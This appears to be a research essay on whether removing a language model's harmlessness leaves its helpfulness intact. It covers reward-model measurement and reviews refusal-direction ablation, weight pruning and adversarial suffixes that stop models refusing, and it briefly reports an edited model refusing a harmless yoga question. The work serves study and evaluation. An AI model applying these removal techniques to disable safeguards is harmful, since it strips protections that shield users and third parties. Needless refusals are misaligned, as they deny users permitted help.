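Whether helpfulness stays constant when harmlessness goes depends on the prompts. Suppose the reward in training was $H+S$, with $H$ for helpfulness and $S$ for harmlessness, and an attack removes $S$ by a degree $\alpha$, from 0 for the intact model to 1 for complete removal. By the reweighting formula for preference training, the model is then

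$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{H(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,S(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

As $\alpha$ rises, the logarithm of each response's probability changes at the rate $-(S-\mathbb{E}[S])/\beta$. Responses that are more harmless than the model's average become less likely, and the others become more likely. Multiplying this rate by $H$ and averaging over the model's responses gives the change in mean helpfulness:

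$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[H]\;=\;-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[H\,(S-\mathbb{E}[S])\big]\;=\;-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(H,S)}{\beta}.$$

The covariance is taken over the responses the model might give to one prompt at that stage of the attack. It is positive if the more harmless responses also tend to be more helpful, and negative if they tend to be less helpful. The same steps work for any other property in place of $H$. For $S$ itself, the rate is $-\operatorname{Var}(S)/\beta$, which is never positive, so harmlessness cannot rise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a closely related result for training and used it to explain why models come to agree with users' false beliefs. In their version, preference training increases a behaviour when that behaviour is overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses.

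For an ordinary prompt, such as a request to summarize a report, almost every plausible response is equally harmless. $S$ therefore hardly varies, the covariance is close to zero, and removing $S$ should leave helpfulness nearly unchanged. For a harmful prompt, a response that does what the user asked has a high $H$ and a low $S$, while a refusal has a low $H$ and a high $S$. The covariance is negative, so removing $S$ raises measured helpfulness.

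The rise can be large. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the starting model is equally likely to refuse a harmful request ($H=0$, $S=2$) or to comply ($H=2$, $S=-2$). With both rewards, the total is 2 for refusal and 0 for compliance, so the model complies with probability $1/(1+e^2)$, about 0.12. Without $S$, the total is 0 for refusal and 2 for compliance, and the probability of complying rises to about 0.88.

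| Share of $S$ removed | Probability of compliance | Mean $H$ | Mean $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1.52 |
| Half | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| All | 0.88 | 1.76 | −1.52 |

The model has learned nothing new, but its mean helpfulness on this prompt is seven times as high. The rate of change also rises from 0.84 at the start to 2.0 at the halfway point, where probability is evenly split and a small change has the largest effect.

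If researchers combine the two kinds of prompt in one score, the rise on harmful prompts can hide a loss on ordinary ones. Suppose helpfulness rises by 1.52 points on 10% of the test prompts, as in this example, while a clumsy attack lowers it by 0.15 points on each of the others. The average rises by 0.017 points, well within any reasonable margin, although the model has become less helpful on 90% of the prompts. The helpfulness margin should therefore apply only to ordinary prompts. A rise on harmful prompts is part of losing harmlessness, and researchers can report it separately.

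OpenAI evaluated its safe-completion training along these lines. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* uses about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT's use and reports results separately for benign, dual-use and malicious ones. The paper's automatic classifier tended to label arguable cases as malicious, so the division is imperfect. The paper also averages helpfulness over safe responses only, which is sensible for comparing two safe models but would hide the effect of an attack. In the example above, refusals are the only safe responses, so the average would be zero before and after the attack, even though the model went from mostly refusing to mostly complying.

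### How well the covariances match real models

*Llama 2* provides some direct support for the negative covariance on harmful prompts. Meta scored responses to its safety test set with both of its reward models, and the paper shows safe responses with high safety and low helpfulness scores, and unsafe responses with low safety and high helpfulness scores. However, these are responses to many different prompts, while the formula concerns different responses to the same prompt.

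Training experiments give similar evidence. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a strong negative relation between safety and helpfulness across differently trained versions of models that use tools ($R^2=0.77$). Training a model for both at once only moved it along the same line. Yet responses in which a model gathered information with its tools and then offered the user clear options without acting usually scored perfectly for safety and highly for helpfulness. If a model gave such responses often, the covariance would be less negative, and removing harmlessness would raise its measured helpfulness by less.

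The claim that the covariance is near zero on ordinary prompts is less certain. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models on Bai and colleagues' data, some only on its harmlessness judgements. On three sets of comparisons from AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction following, the harmlessness-only models picked the better response 16% to 38% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Their scores evidently varied on ordinary prompts and tended to favour the worse answer. On four other sets, in which one response looks good but fails to follow the instruction, the harmlessness-only models were right 64% to 74% of the time, much more often than models trained only for helpfulness.

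Either pattern would produce a side effect. Suppose two answers to an ordinary question have $H=2$ and $H=1$ and are equally likely under the starting model. Removing $S$ raises mean helpfulness from 1.62 to 1.73 if $S$ is half a point higher for the worse answer, and lowers it from 1.82 to 1.73 if $S$ is half a point higher for the better one. Tanwar and Atanasova's results suggest that both cases occur, but don't show how large the effects are, because picking the wrong response counts as an error however small the gap in scores. The models were also versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are far smaller than current reward models.

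### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that the reward is a sum. OpenAI's safe-completion reward is a product, $h\cdot s$, of a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe response gets zero reward, however helpful it is. For any reward that changes with $\alpha$, the same steps give a rate of $\operatorname{Cov}(H,\,dr/d\alpha)/\beta$. If every response to an ordinary prompt is fully safe, then $s=1$ and removing $s$ changes nothing. On a harmful prompt, removing $s$ raises the reward for full compliance from zero to $h$. The two predictions therefore still hold for this reward, although the sizes of the effects differ.

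A single reward model trained on both kinds of judgement may not split into two parts, in which case there is no separate $S$ to subtract. Tanwar and Atanasova found that nearly half of the neurons they associated with one objective were also associated with the other. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from the helpfulness-only model into the mixed one pushed its scores in one direction, and copying it from the harmlessness-only model pushed them in the opposite direction.

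The derivation also assumes that training reached the exact optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that a model's shortfall on the training objective equals $\beta$ times its divergence from that optimum. With $\beta=1$, a shortfall of 0.01 means a divergence of 0.01, so the model is very close to the optimum. With $\beta=0.001$, the value Bai and colleagues used, the same shortfall means a divergence of 10, which is very large. A model can therefore get nearly the best possible score while its response probabilities are quite different from those in the formula.

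Shapira and colleagues call their version of the problem idealized because it lets training choose the probabilities for each prompt independently, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. An attacker who changes those weights to stop refusals may also change how the model summarizes a report, even if $S$ never varied on that task. Real attacks also fine-tune the model or edit its weights instead of subtracting a reward, and some of the harmlessness may already be in the starting model. The formula's prediction of almost no change on ordinary prompts therefore applies to an ideal attack, and a real one may do considerably more damage.

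## Measuring helpfulness with a helpfulness reward model

In practice, an attack may make a model worse at ordinary requests, and researchers can only find out by measuring helpfulness before and after. A helpfulness reward model can score answers to almost any request, including those with no single right answer, and it takes little enough compute to run on thousands of answers. However, its scores have systematic errors that could hide damage from the attack or make a change of style look like damage.

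### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts as a language model, whose last layer turns internal activations into a probability for each possible next token. The developers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. They then train the model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the more helpful one.

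Because people compare the responses and don't score them, training needs a rule that turns scores into comparisons. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y^+$ as the preferred response and $y^-$ as the other, it reduces the loss

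$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind. Pairs that the model misranks by a wide margin therefore have the most influence on training.

When the scores of two responses differ by 0.5, the reward model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 62% of the time. This rises to 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. A single score means nothing by itself, because the loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every response to one prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged. So a recipe that scores 3 isn't necessarily a better answer than legal advice that scores −1.

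Under the formula, even a perfect reward model's predictions will sometimes differ from people's choices. If the true gap in every test pair were 1 point, people would choose the lower-scoring response 27% of the time, and no model could predict their choices with more than 73% accuracy. An accuracy between 70% and 80% may therefore be due as much to disagreement among people as to the model's mistakes.

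### Reward models that researchers can use

The *Safe RLHF* chat models, and the reward and cost models trained alongside them, are all called Beaver. Dai and colleagues trained a new reward model and cost model in each of three rounds, then trained a unified pair on data from all the rounds to judge every chat model by one standard. On test pairs, the unified reward model agreed with the annotators' helpfulness ranking 73.95% of the time, and the unified cost model agreed with their harmlessness ranking 70.44% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other on only 69% of helpfulness judgements, so there may be little room for improvement on this data.

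A score of zero from the cost model marks the border between safe and unsafe because the model's training also compares each response with an imaginary one on that border. The unified version correctly classified responses as safe or unsafe 85.83% of the time. The reward model has no such reference point, so its score alone doesn't show whether a response is helpful.

Researchers can also train a helpfulness reward model on the data that Bai and colleagues collected. The public version, HH-RLHF, keeps the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in separate parts. Tanwar and Atanasova report that people still downloaded it more than 28,000 times a month as of October 2026, and that developers had used it to train over 500 public reward models. The reward models they trained on only the helpfulness comparisons reached 69% to 75% accuracy on held-out pairs.

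A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data is less suitable, because its score mixes the two values. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined such a model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to the score. With the other features held constant, harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2.

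Other models score several attributes at once. ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), has 19 objectives. Its developers froze a trained Bradley–Terry reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and fitted a linear layer to predict a rating for each objective. Another component weights the ratings according to the prompt and combines them. Researchers can use the rating for one objective separately, but that rating still depends on features that the frozen model learned for a different purpose.

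The gaps between ArmoRM's scores are not Bradley–Terry gaps, because its linear layer was trained to predict ratings rather than choices. *reward-lens* (2026) compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score reward model. The average gap between better and worse responses was 4 to 10 points for the Skywork model, depending on the type of pair, but only 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Putting 0.10 into the Bradley–Terry formula would give a 52% chance that the better response is preferred, making a clear difference look like almost none.

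### What accuracy figures show

Some of a reward model's errors are problems with the labels. Revel and colleagues found that the OpenAssistant model disagreed with people on 26% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs, scoring the rejected response higher, even though it had trained on this dataset. An earlier version, trained without HH-RLHF, had disagreed on 43%. Training on the dataset fixed many of these errors but introduced new ones in 8% of all pairs.

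GPT-4 Turbo's labels help explain the reward model's remaining errors. When GPT-4 Turbo favoured one response, it agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference in 73% of the pairs. Many of the human labels were probably mistaken or close to arbitrary, although the two models could also share a bias that people don't have.

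Newer tests use clearer comparisons. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases covering factual accuracy, staying on topic, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. Every case outside the ties has one good response and three worse ones, so a model that guesses would be right 25% of the time (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

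Current models do well on this harder test. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists a score of 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 76.5 for INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The overall score includes safety, so measuring helpfulness requires checking the separate parts.

A high score on RewardBench 2 also doesn't show that a reward model can detect the effect of an attack. The benchmark tests whether it can pick one good answer from four, while an attacked model's answers may be only slightly worse than the original's. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models of that time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results when developers used the models for training. Malik and colleagues report a strong positive correlation for RewardBench 2.

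People also want different things from an answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what individual users prefer, and none scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas. A general helpfulness score therefore measures how well an answer would suit a typical annotator. An attack could make a model less able to adapt to individual users without changing that score much.

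### Measuring an attacked model

To measure the effect of an attack, researchers can send the same ordinary prompts to the original and the attacked model, with the same settings, and score both sets of answers. They subtract one score from the other for each prompt. The table shows an example with invented numbers.

| Request | Original | Attacked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a report | 3.1 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
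| Fix a spreadsheet formula | −1.4 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Plan a week of meals | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Explain the tides | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Translate a letter | −2.3 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Write a short poem | 2.2 | 2.6 | +0.4 |
| Compare two phones | 4.1 | 3.6 | −0.5 |
| Draft a complaint | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| **Mean** | **1.35** | **1.25** | **−0.10** |

The attacked model scores 0.10 points lower on average. Because scores vary far more between prompts than between the two models, pairing the scores by prompt reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.29 to 0.13.

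The researchers can calculate an interval by resampling. They draw eight prompts at random from the eight in the table, allowing repeats, take the mean difference, and do this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the means forms the interval, which here runs from about −0.29 to 0.09. If the researchers had set a margin of 0.2 points, equivalent to people preferring the original's answers 55% of the time, the result would not show that helpfulness survived, because the lower end of the interval is below −0.2.

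A real study needs many more than eight prompts, partly because resampling from so few gives an interval that is somewhat too narrow. The differences in the example have a standard deviation of 0.35. If that were typical and the attack had no true effect, about 27 prompts would give an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the same chance would require about 480 prompts.

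A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so it helps to collect several answers per prompt and average their scores. To compute a confidence interval, the researchers should still resample whole prompts rather than individual answers. Ten answers to each of eight prompts give 80 scores, but a model that handles a prompt badly will probably do so all ten times. Treating the scores as independent would make the interval too narrow.

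The mean can also hide rare but serious failures. An average loss of 0.1 could come from every answer getting slightly worse, or from one answer in 50 getting worse by 5 points. Reporting the share of prompts with a large drop would distinguish these cases.

Two extra comparisons make the result easier to interpret. Scoring two separate sets of answers from the original model shows how much the mean varies by chance. Scoring a model known to be weaker shows whether the reward model can detect a loss, and gives a scale for judging the size of the measured loss. For example, if the weaker model scored 1.0 points below the original, a loss of 0.10 would be 10% of that gap.

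The same proportion lets researchers compare reward models with different scales. If a second reward model shows a loss of 0.004 and a gap of 0.05 to the weaker model, the loss is 8% of the gap, which supports the first result. The second reward model should have a different base model and different training data, or it may repeat the first one's mistakes. Such a model can be difficult to find. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten open reward models it studied, ranked between 3 and 40 on RewardBench in September 2025, and all of them started from Llama 3 or Gemma 2.

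Any reward model that the developer used to train the original chat model is also best avoided. Training pushes the chat model towards answers that this reward model scores highly, including some that people wouldn't like. An attack that undid part of this training would lower the score even if users noticed no difference. Dai and colleagues did not use their unified models in training, but they trained them on the same data as the models they did use.

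Finally, people or a strong language model should compare a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A sample of 200 is enough to catch a large error in the reward model's result, but the 95% interval around a 50% win rate is about 7 percentage points either side. A gap of 0.10 corresponds to a win rate of 47.5% for the attacked model, which is too close to 50% to detect with 200 answers.

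Human and model judges may also disagree about how much more helpful one model is than another. When Dai and colleagues compared their final chat model with Alpaca-7B, GPT-4's helpfulness ratings implied a win rate of about 80%, while human ratings implied 89%.

### Where the score misleads

Harmful prompts inflate an attacked model's helpfulness score, and the effect can be strong. On a set of dangerous requests from RewardBench, Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful-only models scored the refusal above the harmful answer only 0.2% of the time.

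If an attack stops a model from refusing requests that only sound dangerous, its answers to them really do become more helpful. That gain could hide losses on other prompts, so it is better to report scores for these requests separately.

Reward models can also favour longer or better-formatted answers regardless of their content. RM-Bench, which *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes as testing sensitivity to subtle changes in content and resistance to style biases, measures this directly. In its easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard ones the wrong answer does. A model that ignored style would do equally well on both. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives these accuracies:

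| Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 42.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 80.4% | 55.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 93.5% |

When the wrong answer looks better, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model does worse than guessing, and ArmoRM does only slightly better. With either of them, an attack that made a model's answers longer and less accurate could appear to improve helpfulness. The newest Skywork model largely avoids this problem. With any reward model, researchers can report the average answer length and repeat the comparison on prompts where the two models' answers are about equally long.

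Tone seems to matter less. Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite a random 1% of HH-RLHF in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The OpenAssistant model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewriting made the preferred response sound less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a new error rose by 12% to 13%.

The score is also less reliable for text unlike the reward model's training data. The Beaver models were trained on single-turn answers by Alpaca-7B and its successors, which are much weaker than current chat models, so their accuracy on those answers may not carry over to a strong model's long replies. Attacks can make this worse by changing how a model writes. Zhou and colleagues noticed that reward models tended to favour one chat model's answers over those of other large models. If an attack happens to produce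 a style that the reward model scores highly, the score may rise even though people wouldn't find the answers more helpful.

### What training on one value does to a reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova's 54 reward models cover three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which they trained on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part or both, with three random seeds. They tested the models on comparisons from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Guessing would give 50% on each of these five tests:

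| Test | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Adversarial instructions (LLMBar GPTInst) | 22.8% | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Adversarial instructions (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| Dangerous requests, refusal preferred | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Requests that only sound dangerous, answer preferred | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

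In the two LLMBar tests, one response follows the instruction and the other answers a similar but different instruction. The helpful-only models picked the wrong response more than three-quarters of the time. An attacked model might therefore get worse at following instructions but keep or even improve its helpfulness score if its answers were still fluent and willing.

The paper suggests that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust against misleading answers. A simpler explanation is that harmless-only models may just give lower scores to the confident, compliant style that helpful-only models score highly. If so, they would have an advantage whenever the wrong answer has that style, without having learned to check whether a response follows the instruction. This would also fit their results on AlpacaEval Hard, where the better answer usually looks better too and they chose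 the worse one 84% of the time.

Training on both parts did not combine the strengths of the two. Tanwar and Atanasova found that, of the comparisons at least one single-value model got right, the mixed model also got right an average of 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. The share was 96% on AlpacaEval Hard but only 24% on LLMBar Neighbor, mainly because the mixed models behaved like the helpful-only ones there. Even when a mixed model ranked a pair correctly, the gap between the scores was usually smaller.

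To find out where the conflict comes from, the researchers looked for neurons linked to each value. They took the 10% of neurons that were most active when the helpful-only model read helpfulness data, and did the same for the harmless-only model with harmlessness data. The two sets overlapped by about half, compared with 30% for random sets spread over the layers in the same way.

They then switched off each set of neurons in its own model. Without its helpfulness neurons, the helpful-only model lost about 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on harmlessness tests. Without its harmlessness neurons, the harmless-only model lost about 12 points on harmlessness tests and improved slightly on helpfulness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set supports its own value and suppresses the other.

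The individual results also fit a less specific explanation, that switching off a model's most active neurons may simply make its choices more random. The harmless-only model's accuracy fell by about 25 points on the five tests where a refusal is right, and rose by about 26 points on the two where an answer is right. Both changes moved accuracy towards 50%, as happened on nearly all the other two-way tests for both kinds of model. More random choices would raise accuracy wherever it used to be worse than guessing. The paper's finding that scores became more concentrated around zero is consistent with this explanation.

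The evidence about shared neurons comes from the mixed models. Switching these neurons off lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons unique to one value lowered them by at most 1.2. In the copying experiment, researchers scored a test +1 if copying the shared neurons' activity from the two single-value models moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, and −1 if it moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.50, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, which is a clear conflict. On helpfulness tests it was −0.04, compared with 0.09 for random neurons, so there was little sign of conflict.

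The conflict may shrink as reward models grow. For the largest of these small models, with 1.7 billion parameters, the helpful-only version scored 31.9% on LLMBar GPTInst and the harmless-only version 54.4%, a gap about half as large as the smallest GPT-2's. On RewardBench 2's test of staying on topic, its helpful-only version did better than its harmless-only version, the reverse of the average result. The experiments tested only reward models, and a chat model that learns from them is a separate network that could store the two values differently.

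Zhou and colleagues studied larger reward models and also found a trade-off. Their benchmark, RMB, tests models separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. They ranked the top ten models on each and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings, so models that judged one value well tended to judge the other less well. With only ten models, this correlation is not statistically significant. If they chose the ten by overall score, that selection would also lower the correlation, because a model that is weak on one value needs to be strong on the other to make the list.

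Across all 19 reward models in the results, the rankings by accuracy on helpfulness pairs and on harmlessness pairs have a correlation of about +0.69. Models that are better at judging one value therefore tend to be better at judging the other, although individual models can be uneven. ArmoRM, for example, picked the better response in 78.7% of the helpfulness pairs but only 66.3% of the harmlessness pairs. A researcher who needs to measure both values may want a different model for each.

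### Benchmarks, judges and attack studies

A capability benchmark avoids many of these problems, because good writing doesn't turn a wrong answer into a correct one. It can also reveal a loss of knowledge that would be easy to miss from the helpfulness score alone. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024), which compares methods for making models safer, reports that fine-tuning Alpaca only on preferred responses lowered its helpfulness score slightly, from −11.86 to −12.18, but lowered its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 38.6% to 33.2%.

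Another option is to ask a strong language model which of two answers is better. Such a judge can follow written instructions, such as to ignore length or to consider only whether the response does what the user asked. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that the best judges outperformed the best reward models that output a single score. The advantage has since become less clear. On RewardBench 2, *Skill-RM* lists 82.3 for a 32-billion-parameter judge with a detailed rubric, slightly below the 84.1 of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model.

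Judges also have weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tended to be less accurate when the criteria for helpfulness were more complex. Some judges gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety training, but this matters less if the prompts are ordinary. Since judges, benchmarks and reward models fail in different ways, researchers can be more confident in a result that all three support.

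In the attack study *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM to score responses on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, using 2,000 test cases. It is unclear how many other attack studies report a score of this kind.

Stealthiness is one minus the change in reward, so how to interpret it depends on the scale of the scores. In *reward-lens*, better and worse responses differed by only 0.02 to 0.10 on ArmoRM's combined score. If scores for single attributes differ by similar amounts, the reward could change by as much as the usual gap between a better and a worse answer, and stealthiness would still be at least 0.90. Dividing the change in reward by the gap between the original model and a known weaker one would show how much quality the attacked model had lost.

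## The case that harmlessness can be removed alone

The claim that an attacker can remove harmlessness and keep helpfulness rests on three premises. First, refusal depends on a small part of the model. Second, ordinary tasks hardly use that part, so a model without it should be about as helpful as before. Third, further training also produces a model that complies with harmful requests and still works well, without anyone having to find that part. Most of the evidence is refusal counts and capability benchmarks, which are less direct evidence about harmlessness and helpfulness themselves.

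### Refusal depends on a small part of the model

A chat model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers. The residual stream can contain a lot of that pattern or none, just as a ship's course can have a large northward component or none.

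In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a "refusal direction" by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Erasing this direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that it could not provide the information because yoga was potentially harmful. The researchers found such a direction in all 13 chat models they studied, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

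The two interventions together are stronger evidence than either alone. Erasing a direction might stop refusals by breaking the model, but adding a direction that only kept the model working would not produce fluent refusals. Since a model that writes nonsense also doesn't refuse, Arditi and colleagues checked the edited models' answers with a classifier for harmful content.

The same refusal direction was also involved in a very different attack, in which a string of meaningless characters after a harmful request makes the model comply. The string reduced the activations' component along this direction to about the level of a harmless request, while a random string of the same length did not. This test covered only one string and one small model.

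The edit worked better on some models than others. The table shows how often edited models complied with 159 harmful requests, with and without the standard system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation).

| Edited model | With system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
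| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but Arditi and colleagues found signs that the wording alone does not explain the difference. The edited Llama 2 models could evidently still refuse sometimes, so the direction is not the only source of refusals in that family. The remaining refusals give little protection in practice, because anyone who has the weights also chooses the system prompt.

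In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by looking at weights instead of activations. They estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that scored high for safety but not for ordinary use. Removing less than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%.

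The researchers describe the model's usefulness as largely unaffected, but its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests could fall from 0.58 to just above 0.50. Guessing would give about 0.38, so a drop to 0.50 would erase 40% of the model's advantage over guessing. A second kind of edit, which did less damage, relied on the fact that a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, called ranks. The researchers removed a few ranks that mattered for safety and did not overlap with those that mattered for ordinary use. In one case, compliance with harmful requests rose to 71% under normal conditions and accuracy stayed at 0.58.

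The 3% figure, roughly 200 million weights, counts only what remained after the researchers set aside every weight that was also important for ordinary use. When they skipped that step and removed the weights that mattered most for safety, accuracy fell to 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important rank from each matrix lowered it to 0.38. Much of what a model uses to refuse is therefore also essential to everything else it does. Wei and colleagues point out that a proper refusal depends on ordinary abilities, since the model must understand the request and compose a suitable reply. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that refusal also needs some weights that matter little for ordinary tasks, and that removing these is enough to stop the model from refusing.

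### Different kinds of refusal, and a separate representation of harm

Models decline requests for many reasons, and a single direction may not cover them all. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 groups of prompts. Some groups concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others contained requests that were too vague to answer or needed abilities the model lacked.

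The researchers compared the directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular, so by this measure there is no single refusal direction. Yet adding any of the 11 to the model's activations had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for more information.

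These two findings are compatible if the directions share a component. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared component and one of its own, and that all these components are equally long and at right angles to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, but adding either one also adds the shared component, which may be what makes the model refuse. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they broke the activations down into simpler features. A core set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and others were specific to a topic or style.

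They also erased the direction for safety refusals. In a balanced test set, where the unedited model refused half of the prompts it should decline, safety refusals collapsed, while refusals of vague or impossible requests remained at roughly 30% to 50%. This counts against the idea that one direction controls every refusal, but it supports the case for selective removal. An attacker would prefer to keep those other refusals, because a model that asks for a missing detail is more useful than one that guesses.

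Another objection is that erasing refusal may leave much of harmlessness in place. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's request, the activations mostly reflected whether the request was harmful. At the last token before the reply, they mostly reflected whether the model would refuse. The activations at the earlier token still reflected whether the request was harmful when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

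The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from the earlier point and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was about 0.1. To test whether the two directions had different effects, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

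This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's assessment of harm. The test measured that assessment only through the model's answer, and many refusals also begin with "No", so a push towards refusal might favour that word regardless of what the model represented about the request. Erasing the refusal direction from harmful requests is more informative, because that should make "No" less likely. The models kept answering "Certainly", as they should if they still represented the requests as harmful.

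A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests is no longer harmless, but if Zhao and colleagues are right, it may still represent those requests as harmful. It may still add warnings to its answers or decline in less obvious ways, and it should still be able to help a moderator sort abusive messages from acceptable ones. An attacker benefits if the model keeps that ability, but a defender could also use the model's representation of harmfulness to detect harmful requests.

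### Ordinary tasks hardly use that part

Even if a small part of the model controls refusal, removing it would be costly if the model needed the same part to write code or summarize a report. For a direction, some simple algebra shows how much else an edit removes. Let $r$ be the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and let $W$ be a weight matrix whose output goes into the residual stream. The edit, called directional ablation, replaces $W$ with

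$$W' = W - rr^{\top}W.$$

For an input $x$, the original matrix adds $Wx$ to the residual stream. The number $r^{\top}Wx$ measures how much of the refusal direction this output contains, and the edited matrix adds $Wx - r\,(r^{\top}Wx)$, which removes that component. Because $r^{\top}r=1$, $r^{\top}W'=r^{\top}W-r^{\top}W=0$, so the edited matrix cannot write anything along $r$ for any input. Arditi and colleagues show that editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream is equivalent to erasing the direction while the model runs.

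Now take another direction $v$, also of length one, that the model uses for something an attacker wants to keep. If the cosine between $v$ and $r$ is $c$, the edit turns $v$ into $v' = v - c\,r$, and

$$\|v'\|^2 = 1 - 2c^2 + c^2 = 1 - c^2.$$

The direction loses a share $c^2$ of its squared length. Whether $c$ is positive or negative makes no difference.

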